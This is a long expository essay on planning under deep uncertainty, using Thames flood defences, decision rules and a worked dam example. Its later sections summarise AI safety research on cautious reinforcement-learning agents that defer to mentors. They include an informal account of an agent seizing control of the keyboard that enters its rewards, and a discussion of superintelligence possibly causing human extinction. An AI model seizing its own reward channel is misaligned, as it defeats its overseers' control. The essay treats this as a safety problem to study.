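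London's flood defences follow a larger plan of this type. The Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river, closes to keep storm tides out of the city, and 330 kilometres of walls and embankments line the estuary. In 2012, the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, adopted a plan that runs to 2100. According to the Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the plan assumes that the sea will rise by 90 centimetres by 2100, but can be adapted to a rise of up to 2.7 metres. The plan sets out several possible sequences of work, called *adaptive pathways*, and rules for switching between them. The Agency checks ten indicators every five years, including sea level, the condition of the walls and how often the Barrier closes, and updates the whole plan every ten years.

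The Thames Barrier can close about 50 times a year on average before it becomes hard to maintain. As the sea rises, it will have to close more often, unless the Environment Agency and other owners raise the walls upstream so that they can let higher tides through. The Agency moved the deadline for raising those walls from the original 2065 to 2050 in the first full update, which *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* summarises. The required heights stay the same when a deadline moves.

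The Agency also has to decide how to replace or upgrade the Barrier. The new arrangement must be working by 2070, and the Agency brought the deadline for the decision forward from 2050 to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and building. It originally favoured two options, but kept all of them open after finding that the costs and benefits were closer than it had thought. There are now seven options, according to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. To keep them open, the Agency must secure land for each one in an area where land is scarce.

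None of the measurements had forced these changes. The Environment Agency's ten-year review found that the sea was rising about as fast as the original plan had assumed, and that the Barrier was not closing significantly more often. The date for the upstream walls moved because the Agency adopted a higher projection of future sea level and had a better model of the Barrier. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, say their model included peaks in the tides that recur over several years and increase the number of closures. Because defences take decades to build, planners must start before the water reaches the top of the wall, so even an adaptive plan depends on forecasts. But an adaptive plan lets the Agency correct a bad forecast before it has built everything.

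### How wrong can the model be?

Some planners have a single best guess and no idea how far it is from the truth. Yakov Ben-Haim, an Israeli engineer, developed *info-gap theory* for them. Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, list it as one of the main methods in the field, alongside RDM and adaptive pathways. The planner first decides on the highest cost she can accept, r. She then works out how far the truth could be from her guess before an option would cost more than that. If U(α) is the set of all cases within a distance α of the best guess, the robustness of option a is

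max{α : c(a, s) ≤ r for every s in U(α)}.

She chooses the option with the greatest robustness.

For the dam, the best guess is the "as modelled" column, where α is 0. At α = 1, surprises can be as severe as the full diversion or the full drought in the table. Suppose that costs change in proportion to the severity of the surprise and that only one of the two happens. The highest cost within distance α is then 10 + 60α for building now, 13 + 17α for building in stages and 16 + 13α for waiting. These are the earlier formulas with α, the severity of the surprise, in place of u, the highest probability of failure. The table shows the robustness of each option for three cost limits.

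| Highest acceptable cost | Build now | Build in stages | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.07 | 0.06 | Over the limit as modelled |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 28 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The choice depends on the cost limit. A utility that can't afford more than 14 should build now and hope that its model is nearly right, while one that can afford 28 should wait. Ben-Haim also measures good surprises with *opportuneness*, which is how far the truth would have to be from the guess for an option to do unusually well. A drought 40% as severe as the one in the table would lower the cost of building now to 8, but the staged dam would cost more than that even in the full drought.

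The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that info-gap theory is Wald's worst-cost rule applied only to the area around a guess. If uncertainty is severe, he argues, the guess may be badly wrong, and an option's performance near it may reveal little about its performance elsewhere. Suppose the utility could build a pipeline that would cost 21 if the neighbour diverted between 10% and 15% of the river, and 18 otherwise. A diversion in that range would damage the intake but be too small to qualify for compensation. With a limit of 20, and leaving drought aside, the pipeline's robustness is 0.10, compared with 0.17 for building now. Info-gap theory therefore ranks building now higher, although building now exceeds the limit for every diversion of more than a sixth of the river and the pipeline exceeds it only for diversions between 10% and 15%.

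Ben-Haim replies that a planner needs to know the worst case to use Wald's rule, whereas info-gap theory sets no upper limit on α. That doesn't answer the pipeline example, because the calculation stops at the first failure and leaves out everything beyond it. He has a better reply when the truth is more likely to be near the best guess than far from it. The more robust option will then often be more likely to stay within the limit, and Ben-Haim has proved that this holds under certain conditions. A planner with no confidence in her guess has no such reason to start from it. She could repeat the calculation from several guesses, or test the options across the whole range, as in RDM.

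In 2012, Jim Hall, Lempert and colleagues applied both RDM and info-gap theory to the same climate policy problem, and the two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations.

### Causes nobody has named

All 23,508 futures in the Colorado study came from a model and ranges that people had chosen. Running a model many times can reveal a dangerous combination of causes already in the model, as it did in southern California, but it can't reveal a cause that the model lacks. A plan that succeeds in every simulated future may still fail because of such a cause.

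The number of failures also isn't an estimate of q, the probability that the model has missed something decisive. The Californian plan failed in about 120 of 200 futures, but this doesn't mean it had a 60% chance of failing, even if the model was right, because the plan would have failed more often if the sample had included more dry futures.

Monitoring effects can help planners respond to causes that nobody has listed, just as a column headed "the reservoir cannot fill" covers more causes than one about the neighbour. The simulated managers on the Colorado responded when Lake Mead fell, whatever the cause. The water utility could agree to stop after the first stage of its dam if inflow was lower than expected for two years running. That rule would not help with a surprise that did all its damage at once, or one that affected something the utility didn't measure. At its first five-year review,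 the Environment Agency had no data on waves in the Thames Estuary, so it could not tell whether they were changing.

Spare capacity can help even when nobody foresees the problem. Engineers designed the Thames Barrier to keep out the sea, but its operators later began closing it when the river was high too, to reduce flooding in west London. After record rainfall in the winter of 2013–14, they closed it 50 times in a year, mainly because of the river. It could cope because, in most years, they had closed it no more than five times.

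Using spare capacity regularly leaves less of it for the next surprise. The Environment Agency's *West London Communities Information Page* warns that the Thames Barrier will become too unreliable for its original purpose if operators keep using it this often for river floods, so the Agency plans to stop using it for smaller river floods. A planner deciding how much spare capacity to buy still needs some idea of how often she will need it and how much it will save, and she can't get either from scenarios that leave out the surprise.

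### Do these methods improve decisions?

The fall from 120 failures to 25 in southern California happened in the model that RAND had used to improve the plan. To find out whether the methods work in practice, researchers would have to compare many agencies that used them with similar agencies that didn't, over the decades it takes for a water plan to succeed or fail. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) lists a fuller evaluation of the method's effects among the work still to do.

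*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment in which people recommended a way of managing a fishery under great uncertainty, using software that showed some of them forecasts and others scenarios. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst ones. The experiment shows that presenting scenarios can change what people choose, but not that they would do better in a real fishery, where the future may lie outside the range they saw.

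A Columbia University outline of a similar fisheries experiment proposed a harder test, in which researchers would leave the most successful strategy out of the options they gave participants and measure how many found it themselves. Planners on the Colorado River also had to look for a strategy beyond their existing options when their four packages proved too weak for the driest futures.

Planners must also choose a measure of robustness. In the dam example, the worst-cost rule favoured waiting and minimax regret favoured the staged dam. Bonham, Kasprzyk and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive and Multimetric Robustness Tradeoffs in the Colorado River Basin*, point out that the choice of measure can change which policy seems most robust, and that people may choose a measure before they understand its consequences.

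Water managers have adopted these methods more than other planners have. An alliance of ten large American water utilities recommends them as best practice, and researchers have extended RDM to help with new rules for sharing the Colorado River's water, due by 2026. Adoption is slow elsewhere. Schlumberger and colleagues surveyed specialists through a mailing list with more than 1,400 members and, after adding their own suggestions, identified 28 resources, including guides and games, and 16 software tools. They found many introductions, often about water, but little technical guidance on applying a particular method, and the tools worked poorly on large problems.

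The Thames plan is still at an early stage. The Environment Agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) in August 2026, but the first deadline for raising the walls is not until 2040.

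## When does doubt about one's model favour doing less or waiting?

Doubt about a model favours restraint only if acting would cost more than holding back when the model fails, and a planner often can't tell whether it would. Economists, decision analysts and computer scientists have studied simpler problems where they can prove the answer. In several of these, doubt makes a smaller action or a delay the better choice. Each proof depends on a condition that a planner can check against her own decision.

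### An action of uncertain strength

William Brainard, an American economist, published the best-known case in 1967. He considered a central bank that wants to bring inflation back to a target but isn't sure how strongly inflation will respond to interest rates. The water utility could face the same problem. Suppose its water is 10 units too hard and a sack of softener removes 2 units on average, so five sacks seem right. But batches vary, and this one is equally likely to remove 4 units per sack or nothing. The operator has to add the whole dose before she can test the result. Very hard water clogs pipes and very soft water corrodes them, so she measures the loss by the square of the distance from the target.

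Five sacks will lower the hardness by 20 units or not at all. Either way the water ends up 10 units from the target, a loss of 100, the same as doing nothing. Two and a half sacks will lower it by 10 units or not at all. The loss is then 0 or 100, and the average of 50 is the lowest of any dose.

In general, let x be the gap to close, r the size of the action, k the average effect of one unit of action, and σ² the variance of that effect. The expected loss is

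(x − kr)² + σ²r².

The first part disappears if r = x/k, but the second keeps growing as r grows. The sum is lowest when

r = x/(k + σ²/k).

With x = 10, k = 2 and σ² = 4, this gives 10/(2 + 2) = 2.5, instead of the 5 that would be right if the effect were certain. Barlevy explains in *Policymaking under uncertainty* that the policymaker accepts missing the target on average to make the result less variable.

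Only uncertainty that the action multiplies has this effect. If the hardness of the incoming water is also uncertain, with a variance of 9, the expected loss rises by 9 at every dose, so the best dose is still 2.5 sacks. Brainard's formula also assumes that the two uncertainties are independent. If the softener instead works best when the water is harder than expected, a larger dose offsets some of the variation in the water, and the best dose can be more than five sacks if that variation is large enough. Barlevy points out that Brainard was careful to limit his result, though people sometimes cite it as a general rule for coping with uncertainty.

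The dam meets Brainard's condition for the neighbour's reaction but not for drought. A larger dam provokes a more expensive reaction, which makes building now cost 54 more than waiting and the staged dam only 14 more. In a drought, the utility loses more the less it has built. A planner therefore has Brainard's reason to build less if the main worry is the neighbour, but not if it is drought.

### Why some studies recommended doing more

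Around 2000, several economists applied worst-case rules to central banks and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Thomas Sargent in 1999 and Marc Giannoni in 2002 found that a bank that doubts its model should respond more strongly to some kinds of news. Barlevy argues that the difference came from asymmetries in the problem rather than from the worst-case rule. Whether doubt favours a stronger or weaker response depends, for example, on whether an overly strong action would do more damage than an overly weak one.

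He first considers Brainard's problem for a policymaker who knows only the limits of the effect and wants to minimise the worst expected loss. If a sack of softener removes between 1 and 3 units of hardness, the best dose is 10/2 = 5 sacks, the same as with no doubt at all, because it leaves the water 5 units off target at either extreme. The best dose falls to about 3.3 sacks if the range is 1 to 5, and rises to about 6.7 if it is 0.5 to 2.5. So the operator should do less if the softener could be far stronger than her best guess of 2, and more if it could be far weaker.

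If she can't rule out that the softener makes the water harder, she should use none under the worst-case rule. The change is abrupt, since she should use five sacks if the range is 0.1 to 3.9 but none if it is −0.1 to 4.1. With the second range, using none instead of five sacks only reduces the worst possible miss from 10.5 units to 10. If the softener has its average effect, five sacks would hit the target exactly, while using none would leave the water 10 units off. Barlevy writes that the approach has "a certain tail-wagging-the-dog aspect" in cases like this.

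To explain Sargent's result, he considers a policymaker who doesn't know how long shocks last. Suppose the softener is now reliable, but the river's hardness varies from week to week and the operator has to choose each dose before she can test that week's water. She knows that between 0.5 and 0.9 of one week's excess hardness carries over to the next, and she has to choose a fixed fraction of last week's excess to treat for. The middle of the range, 0.7, would be wrong by 0.2 at either extreme, but the error does about four times as much damage if the true fraction is 0.9, because excesses then last longer and build up. On these figures, the worst-case rule sets the fraction at about 0.77, and the ordinary expected-cost rule, with equal odds on 0.5 and 0.9, sets it at about 0.82. Both are above 0.7 because treating too little is the more dangerous error.

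In Giannoni's case, the central bank cares about both inflation and output but doesn't know how much output it must give up to bring inflation down. Suppose a shock adds 10 to inflation, and the bank considers a miss on output as bad as an equal miss on inflation. If each unit of lost output lowers inflation by one unit, the bank should let inflation stay 5 above target and output fall by 5. If a unit of lost output might lower inflation by only half a unit, the worst-case rule lets inflation stay 8 above target. Output then falls by at most 4, whereas holding inflation to 5 above target could have required a fall of 10. The bank fights inflation less but protects output more, so whether it is "doing more" depends on which one you look at. Such doubt about the trade-off is realistic, since Vansteenberghe (2026) finds in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*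 that credible methods of estimating it can leave a range of values instead of a single one.

### The best-looking option is probably overrated

A planner who chooses the plan with the highest estimated value has a separate reason to doubt that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose three plans are each worth nothing, and analysts estimate their values with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so a planner who picks that plan and believes its estimate will be disappointed by that amount on average. With 30 plans, the average disappointment is about 2.

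Likewise, the lowest of several cost estimates is likely to be too low. Building now had the lowest of the utility's three modelled costs, at 10. If those figures contain errors of this kind, the gain of 6 over waiting (G in the general rule) is probably too large, even if nothing is missing from the table.

The average disappointment is smaller when the plans differ in true value, because the planner then more often chooses the plan that is actually best, but it shrinks less than the original paper suggested. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) gives an average disappointment of 0.54 for three plans whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation. The planner picks the best of these plans 73% of the time. When the true values are two standard deviations apart, the disappointment is 0.21, not the 0.05 originally reported,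 and the planner picks the best plan 92% of the time.

Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards the value that is typical of such plans, and moving unreliable estimates further. Let m be the average true value of plans of this type, s the standard deviation of their true values, and e the standard error of the estimate. If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, the adjusted estimate is

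m + (estimate − m) × s²/(s² + e²).

Suppose m is 0 and s is 5. Analysts value a novel plan at 10 with an error of 10, and a familiar plan at 6 with an error of 2.5. The adjustment multiplies the novel plan's estimate by 25/125, or a fifth, which lowers it to 2. It multiplies the familiar plan's estimate by four-fifths, which lowers it to 4.8, so the familiar plan is now the better choice. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), an introduction to the subject, argues that the adjustment therefore leads to better choices as well as fewer disappointments.

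The ranking changed because the two plans' estimates had different errors. If both errors had been 5, both estimates would have halved and the novel plan would still have ranked first. Analysts who underestimate a novel plan's error can therefore miss the reversal, and the record of overconfident error bars suggests they often will underestimate it. An analyst who put the novel plan's error at 5 instead of 10 would have adjusted its estimate to 5, just ahead of the familiar plan's 4.8.

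The adjustment doesn't always favour familiar plans, either. If the true value of novel plans varies more, with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 5, the novel plan's adjusted value is half its estimate. It is then the better plan again, at 5 against 4.8 for the familiar one. The adjustment also gives no reason to do nothing when m is zero, since a positive estimate stays positive however far it shrinks. Doing nothing becomes attractive if plans of this type have usually made things worse. If their average value is −3, with a standard deviation of 5, the novel plan's adjusted value is −0.4, so she should reject it, while the familiar plan is still worth 4.2.

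The planner needs a record of similar plans to estimate m and s. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) describes a related method, evaluated at Meta, that reduced the bias in selected results more than existing methods did, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. A company that runs many experiments can see how large real effects usually are, but a utility that builds one dam in a generation has to borrow other utilities' records and decide again which dams count as similar.

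### What is a pause worth?

A planner can also respond to doubt by waiting to learn more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that waiting has a value which ordinary expected-cost comparisons can miss. They considered whether to develop a natural area when the development is irreversible. If people will later know more about what the area is worth untouched, developing it now has an extra cost, because it removes the chance to use what they learn. A planner should count this cost even if she is indifferent to risk. Economists call it the *quasi-option value* of preserving the area.

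Suppose the utility thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has failed, split equally between the neighbour and the drought. The expected cost is 18.25 for building now, 15.1 for building in stages and 17.95 for waiting, so the staged dam is the best choice on present knowledge. "Waiting" here means going without the dam for the whole period the costs cover. The utility could instead pause for a year, at a cost of 2, and then choose among all three options.

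If the pause reveals which column of the table is true, the utility can choose the cheapest option in that column. The expected cost, before adding the 2, is then

0.7 × 10 + 0.15 × 16 + 0.15 × 5 = 10.15,

which is 4.95 less than the staged dam. If the pause reveals nothing, the utility builds in stages and has lost 2. The pause is therefore worth its price only if the chance of revealing the true column is above 2/4.95, or about 40%.

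The 4.95 includes a saving of 2.1 from the cases in which the model turns out to be right, since the utility can then build the full dam with confidence. Waiting to learn more can reduce costs by removing a doubt that would have led the utility to build too little.

The staged dam also makes the pause less valuable, because it already limits the damage from a surprise. If the utility could only build now or wait, full information would save 7.8, and the pause would need only a 26% chance of revealing the true column to be worthwhile.

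What the utility tries to find out matters too. Suppose it spends the year asking the upstream authority how the authority would react. If the authority would divert the river, the utility should wait. If it wouldn't, the utility should build now, whether or not there is a drought. A reliable answer from the authority is worth the whole 4.95. A study that revealed only whether the drought will come would save just 0.75, so the utility shouldn't spend 2 on it even if it were certain to succeed.

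A planner who has thought of neither surprise can't make these calculations, but she can use a simpler version. A pause is worthwhile if the chance that it will change her choice, multiplied by the average saving when it does, exceeds its cost. She may be able to learn from her file of past projects how often a delay revealed something decisive. The estimate should cover only what waiting can reveal. If the neighbour won't say what it would do, the utility may find out only by starting to build, and it would then learn more from a small first stage than from a pause.

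### Flexibility without a list of reasons

In 1979, the economist David Kreps modelled people who value keeping their options open. Suppose a woman has to book a restaurant today and will choose her meal tomorrow. She prefers a restaurant that serves both fish and steak to one that serves only fish or only steak. If she already knew which dish she would want, a restaurant serving only that dish would suit her just as well, so she evidently expects to learn something before she chooses.

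Kreps assumed that adding a dish never makes a menu worse, and that a dish which adds nothing to one menu adds nothing to a larger menu either. He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy these conditions chooses as though she had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu M by

sum over s of [max over d in M of u(d, s)],

where s is a possible taste, d is a dish on the menu, and u(d, s) is the value of that dish to someone with that taste. The list comes from her choices, and she doesn't need to be able to name anything on it. Kreps later suggested using this approach for contingencies that people can't foresee. A utility might buy land for two different dam sites in the same spirit, without saying what could go wrong at either.

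Kreps's theorem shows that paying for unexplained flexibility can be consistent. But like Karni and Vierø's theory, it gives an undecided planner no figure, so the utility can't use it to work out how much the second site is worth. For the dam, the value of having more options also depends on how much the utility will learn before choosing. If it will certainly learn the true column, adding the staged dam to the other two options is worth nothing, because the staged dam is not the cheapest in any column. If it will learn nothing, adding the staged dam lowers the expected cost by 2.85.

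### When the prospect of learning favours commitment

Arrow and Fisher's result doesn't mean that expecting to learn more is always a reason to commit to less now, as Larry Epstein showed in 1980. Some commitments make later choices possible instead of closing them off.

Suppose the utility can spend 3 today, which it can't recover, on foundations strong enough for a taller dam. In ten years it will decide whether to add the extra height, which will save 20 if demand turns out to be high and lose 20 if demand turns out to be low. The chance of high demand is 40%. If the utility expects to learn nothing more about demand by then, adding the height has an expected loss of 4, so it wouldn't add it and the foundations would be wasted. If it will know the demand by then, it will add the height only when demand is high. The expected saving is 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the foundations are worth their cost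 of 3. Here the prospect of learning makes irreversible spending today more attractive.

Epstein's condition concerns how the value of committing a little more today depends on what the planner will believe later. In ten years she will assign some probability p to high demand. The foundations will then be worth 40p − 20 if that is positive, and nothing otherwise. Plotted against p, this value is flat and then rises, so the curve is *convex* (it bends upwards). Better information spreads p out towards 0 and 1, which raises the average of a convex curve and favours more commitment. If the curve bends downwards, better information favours less commitment. Developing the natural area in Arrow and Fisher's example produces a downward-bending curve, because the developer gives up the choice between building and preserving.

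A planner who wants to justify a delay by the chance to learn should ask which action would let her use what she learns. Buying land, training engineers or drilling test wells commits money now but may leave more choices open than doing nothing.

### An agent that assumes the worst

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an artificial agent that holds back from new kinds of action without needing a list of disasters to avoid, since its designers can't list them all. The agent is a *reinforcement learner*, a program that chooses actions, receives an observation and a numerical reward after each one, and is designed to collect as much reward as it can over time.

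The agent starts with a huge set of *world-models*. Each is a rule that predicts the observations and rewards that would follow any sequence of actions. The agent gives each world-model a probability and updates it with Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. It also has a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted program and can choose an action on the agent's behalf. At each step, the agent does the following:

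1. It takes the most probable world-models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β.
2. For each policy, meaning a plan for how to act in every situation, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of those models. It selects the policy for which this lowest figure is highest. The figure is the policy's *pessimistic value*.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the expected reward if that mentor were in charge of that world.
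4. It defers to the mentor if the result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is zero.

An invented example shows how β affects the agent. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the agent has four world-models and two possible actions.

| World-model | Probability | Reward from familiar action | Reward from new action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
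| B | 30% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 8% | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 2% | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximised expected reward would choose the new action, which has an expected reward of 0.78, over the familiar one, which has 0.49. With β at 85%, the pessimistic agent considers only A and B and also chooses the new action. With β at 95%, it also has to consider C, under which the new action earns nothing, so it chooses the familiar one. With β at 99%, it considers D as well, which gives both actions a pessimistic value of zero, and the agent defers to its mentor.

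The main theorem says that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to make an event happen. Take any event that has not happened before. Among the agent's world-models is one that agrees with the truth until the event happens and then predicts a reward of zero for ever. As long as the event has not happened, no evidence can tell this model apart from the true one, so it keeps the same probability relative to the truth. If β is high enough for the agent to keep considering it, any action that causes the event has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then chooses another action or defers. Let w be the probability that the agent gave this model at the start. The chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

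(1 − β)/w.

The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If w is one in a million and the designers will accept a 1% chance of failure, β must be at least 99.999999%. Events that are harder to describe generally have a lower w and require a higher β. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a period first, so that the true model has gained probability by the time the agent takes over.

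The theorem assumes that the agent's set contains the true world-model. It also assumes that a program could detect the event within certain limits on time and memory, since otherwise the set might not contain the model that predicts zero reward. To prevent a disaster altogether, the designers must trust the mentor not to cause it. Nobody has to name the disaster, but the agent's set must already contain a model in which it matters. The utility's planner, whose first table left out the neighbour's reaction, has no such set. No computer could run the agent with a set that large.

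The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. If the first cure for a disease counts as an event of this kind, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not produce it. The guarantee also no longer covers an event once the mentor has caused it, so the agent may cause it again.

### Will it ever act for itself?

Cohen and Hutter also proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor would from the same situation, and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, in the long run it chooses heads more than half the time.

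These results set no limit on how long the agent may wait before acting. The paper's first author, Michael Cohen, posted a plainer account online under the same title, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020). He wrote that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting, and that he didn't know how useful it would be if it were pessimistic enough to be safe. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, commented that such an agent might always defer. The theorem on deferring rules that out for any β below 100%, but a delay longer than the agent's working life would have the same effect. In an earlier experiment, which the paper cites, Chris Gaskett found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good in simpler learning programs.

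Cohen thinks moderate pessimism might be enough to stop an agent seizing control of its own reward. Suppose an operator types in the agent's rewards. The agent might have one model in which the reward measures how satisfied the operator is, and another in which it is whatever number somebody types. Taking over the keyboard would earn a high reward under the second model but little under the first, because it would leave the operator dissatisfied. An agent that considers both models and assumes the worst would therefore leave the keyboard alone. Cohen and Hutter present this as an informal argument and say they have not settled the matter.

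Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, explain why an agent like this needs a mentor. They imagine two untried actions, one leading to high rewards for ever and the other to low rewards for ever. Without other information, the agent can't tell them apart, and caution gives it no reason to prefer either. They also criticise guarantees that compare the agent with its mentor only from the situation the agent has already reached, and they count Cohen and Hutter's among these. An agent that has ruined everything can satisfy such a guarantee, because by then the mentor couldn't do any better.

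Their own agent asks a mentor for help when its situation is unlike any it has seen before. They prove that if the agent and the mentor start from the same place, the agent's average shortfall behind the mentor falls towards zero, as does the rate at which it asks for help. The proof assumes that lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones. The guaranteed progress can be extremely slow when situations differ in many ways. If n numbers describe a situation, halving the guaranteed average shortfall takes roughly 2²ⁿ⁺² times as many steps, which is 16 times for one number and about 4 million times for ten. The agent may learn faster in practice, since the guarantee only limits how badly it can do.

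In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) replaced the worst-case calculation with ordinary expected reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the designers make the agent believe that a reward as low as −L is possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and much to lose. Suppose L is 100, a familiar action earns 0.9, and a new one would earn 1 unless it leads to −100. The agent will try the new action only if it puts the chance of that loss below about 0.1%. If the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random for short spells so that the agent can learn from them, and the chance of starting such a spell falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million.

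The new agent can learn from several mentors, and Ebtekar and Cohen prove how quickly it improves, which the 2020 paper could not do. Over a long enough run of T steps, it does noticeably worse than its best mentor in only slightly more than T^(2/3) steps. Ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 1% of the first million. Their safety guarantee again covers simple events that no mentor has caused, with a tighter bound than before.

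Both of Cohen's agents avoid new actions because their designers set the possible rewards so that the unknown can bring zero for ever, or −L, but never more than the 1 that familiar actions may already earn. That is a reasonable design if the mentor's usual practice is safe. If the usual practice is itself dangerous, as when a utility goes without a dam before an unforeseen drought, neither agent's guarantee offers any protection.

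## Is holding back the safer default?

Cohen's agents hold back because their designers assumed that D, the extra cost of acting when the model has failed, is positive. Many people assume the same about real decisions and conclude that a planner who can't estimate D should lean towards holding back. Others think that D is just as likely to be negative, that it averages zero, or that it has no definite value.

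Pointing to the unknown doesn't show which of them is right, since people have used it to argue both ways. Rumsfeld made his remark about unknown unknowns when a reporter asked what evidence he had against Iraq, and Crease (2016) reads it as an argument for invading in *Unknown unknowns*. In May 2016, a writer in the *Huffington Post* used the same phrase to warn that the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the world. Crease calls such arguments a fallacy because they treat a lack of evidence as a reason to proceed as if there were evidence. A planner has to know something about the case to give D a sign.

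### Arrangements that have lasted

The oldest argument for a positive D comes from politics. The British politician Edmund Burke attacked the French Revolution in 1790. He held that existing institutions, though imperfect, had stood the test of time, while sudden change has wide consequences that nobody can foresee, as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel summarises him in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026). An old institution has already been through many surprises, including some that nobody noticed or wrote down, so it may protect people from a danger they have never heard of. The designers of an untested replacement can protect people only from the dangers they have thought of.

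Suppose the water utility's present supply has gone 100 years without a disastrous failure. If the chance of one had been 3% a year, the supply would have had only about a 5% chance of lasting that long (0.97¹⁰⁰), so the true risk is probably lower. The planner can conclude this without listing the possible causes of failure, whereas for the new dam she has only her model. The dam might still be safer, because she can't tell from 100 years without a disaster whether the present supply's yearly risk is 1% or 0.01%. The record is also a good guide only if the next century resembles the last, and the drought in the dam example is unlike any in the utility's records.

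In 2016, the political theorist Xavier Marquez defended a limited version of Burke's view. He thinks people should defer to institutions that have lasted through widely varied circumstances without intolerable outcomes. He applies this only to a society's basic institutions, not to particular policies, and only where nobody knows which institutions would be best or how much harm a mistake would do. The condition about outcomes is needed because an institution can last while harming the people who live under it, as slavery did for thousands of years. Marquez did not have water supplies in mind, but his conditions are still useful to the planner. A long record gives the planner most reason to keep the existing arrangement when it covers varied circumstances like those ahead, the results have been bearable, and the alternative is untried.

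Schwitzgebel applies Burke's advice to superintelligent AI systems, which would far surpass people in reasoning. He thinks such a system might well cause human extinction, and that designers could reduce the danger by making it humble, cautious and multilateral. A humble system would accept that somebody who knows less might still be right, as a philosophy professor can accept that a student has understood a passage of Kant better. A cautious system would often refrain from doing what it thought best if that would be disruptive. It would take a small step, see how others reacted, and reassess. Before acting, a multilateral system would seek the support of people and of other AI systems with different goals, without manipulating them.

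Schwitzgebel thinks that even a superintelligence would have blind spots if other superintelligences existed. It might have to carry out all of another system's reasoning to predict that system's choice, and it wouldn't have time. He adds that an agent who simply does what it thinks best may act where 99% of others would not, a danger related to the unilateralist's curse.

Schwitzgebel's proposal favours whatever is already happening, which may not be good. He also draws on Daoism, and imagines a superintelligence that views people as a nature lover views wild animals, letting nature take its sometimes painful course. A reader commented that this attitude would also allow the system to experiment on people or manage them. A system that never intervened might let a preventable plague spread. Taking small steps is safest when a small step shows what a large one would do and conditions are not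 getting worse in the meantime.

### Harms that nobody can undo

D can also be positive because acting risks permanent damage. The best-known statement of the *precautionary principle* comes from the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, where governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The principle is therefore sometimes a reason to build something. The dam could be a precaution against drought, but it could also be the threat, because of the neighbour.

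Philosophers have tried to make the principle precise enough to choose between options. In 2006, Stephen Gardiner defended a version that applies the worst-cost rule only when four conditions hold, most of which he took from John Rawls. The planner must have no probabilities she can trust. She must care little about doing better than the cautious option's worst case. The other options must have outcomes she could hardly accept, and those outcomes must be realistic.

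Suppose any cost above 40 would bankrupt the utility. Building now could cost 70, so Gardiner's principle counts against it if the planner distrusts her probabilities and doesn't mind giving up the savings a full dam might bring. The principle gives her no reason to prefer waiting to the staged dam, because their worst costs are 29 and 30, and neither would bankrupt the utility.

Daniel Steel, in a 2015 book, requires a precaution to pass the same test as the activity it is meant to prevent. If the planner applies the principle to any option that might cost more than 25, she must reject all three options, since even waiting could cost 29. She has to raise the limit until at least one option passes. At a limit of 40, only building now fails. Steel then prefers the least costly precaution that passes, which on the modelled figures is the staged dam, at 13 against 16 for waiting.

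Both versions apply only to harms that somebody can describe. Gardiner requires realistic outcomes, and one of Steel's versions requires a scientifically plausible mechanism that could lead to catastrophe. Neither would have stopped the planner from building the full dam when her table had only the "as modelled" column.

Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare events, and four co-authors argued in 2014 that planners should hold back from some activities even if they can't say how the harm would happen. They are concerned with *ruin*, a loss so complete that no later gains can make up for it. If each exposure to an activity carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 1,000 exposures is 37%, and for 5,000 it is less than 1%. Taleb and his co-authors apply this argument only to harm that could spread through a connected system and become global. They think ordinary risk management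 can deal with a nuclear accident, because the harm is mostly local, but they would restrict genetically modified crops, which might spread everywhere. In their view, people who want to introduce something that could cause global harm have to show that it is safe.

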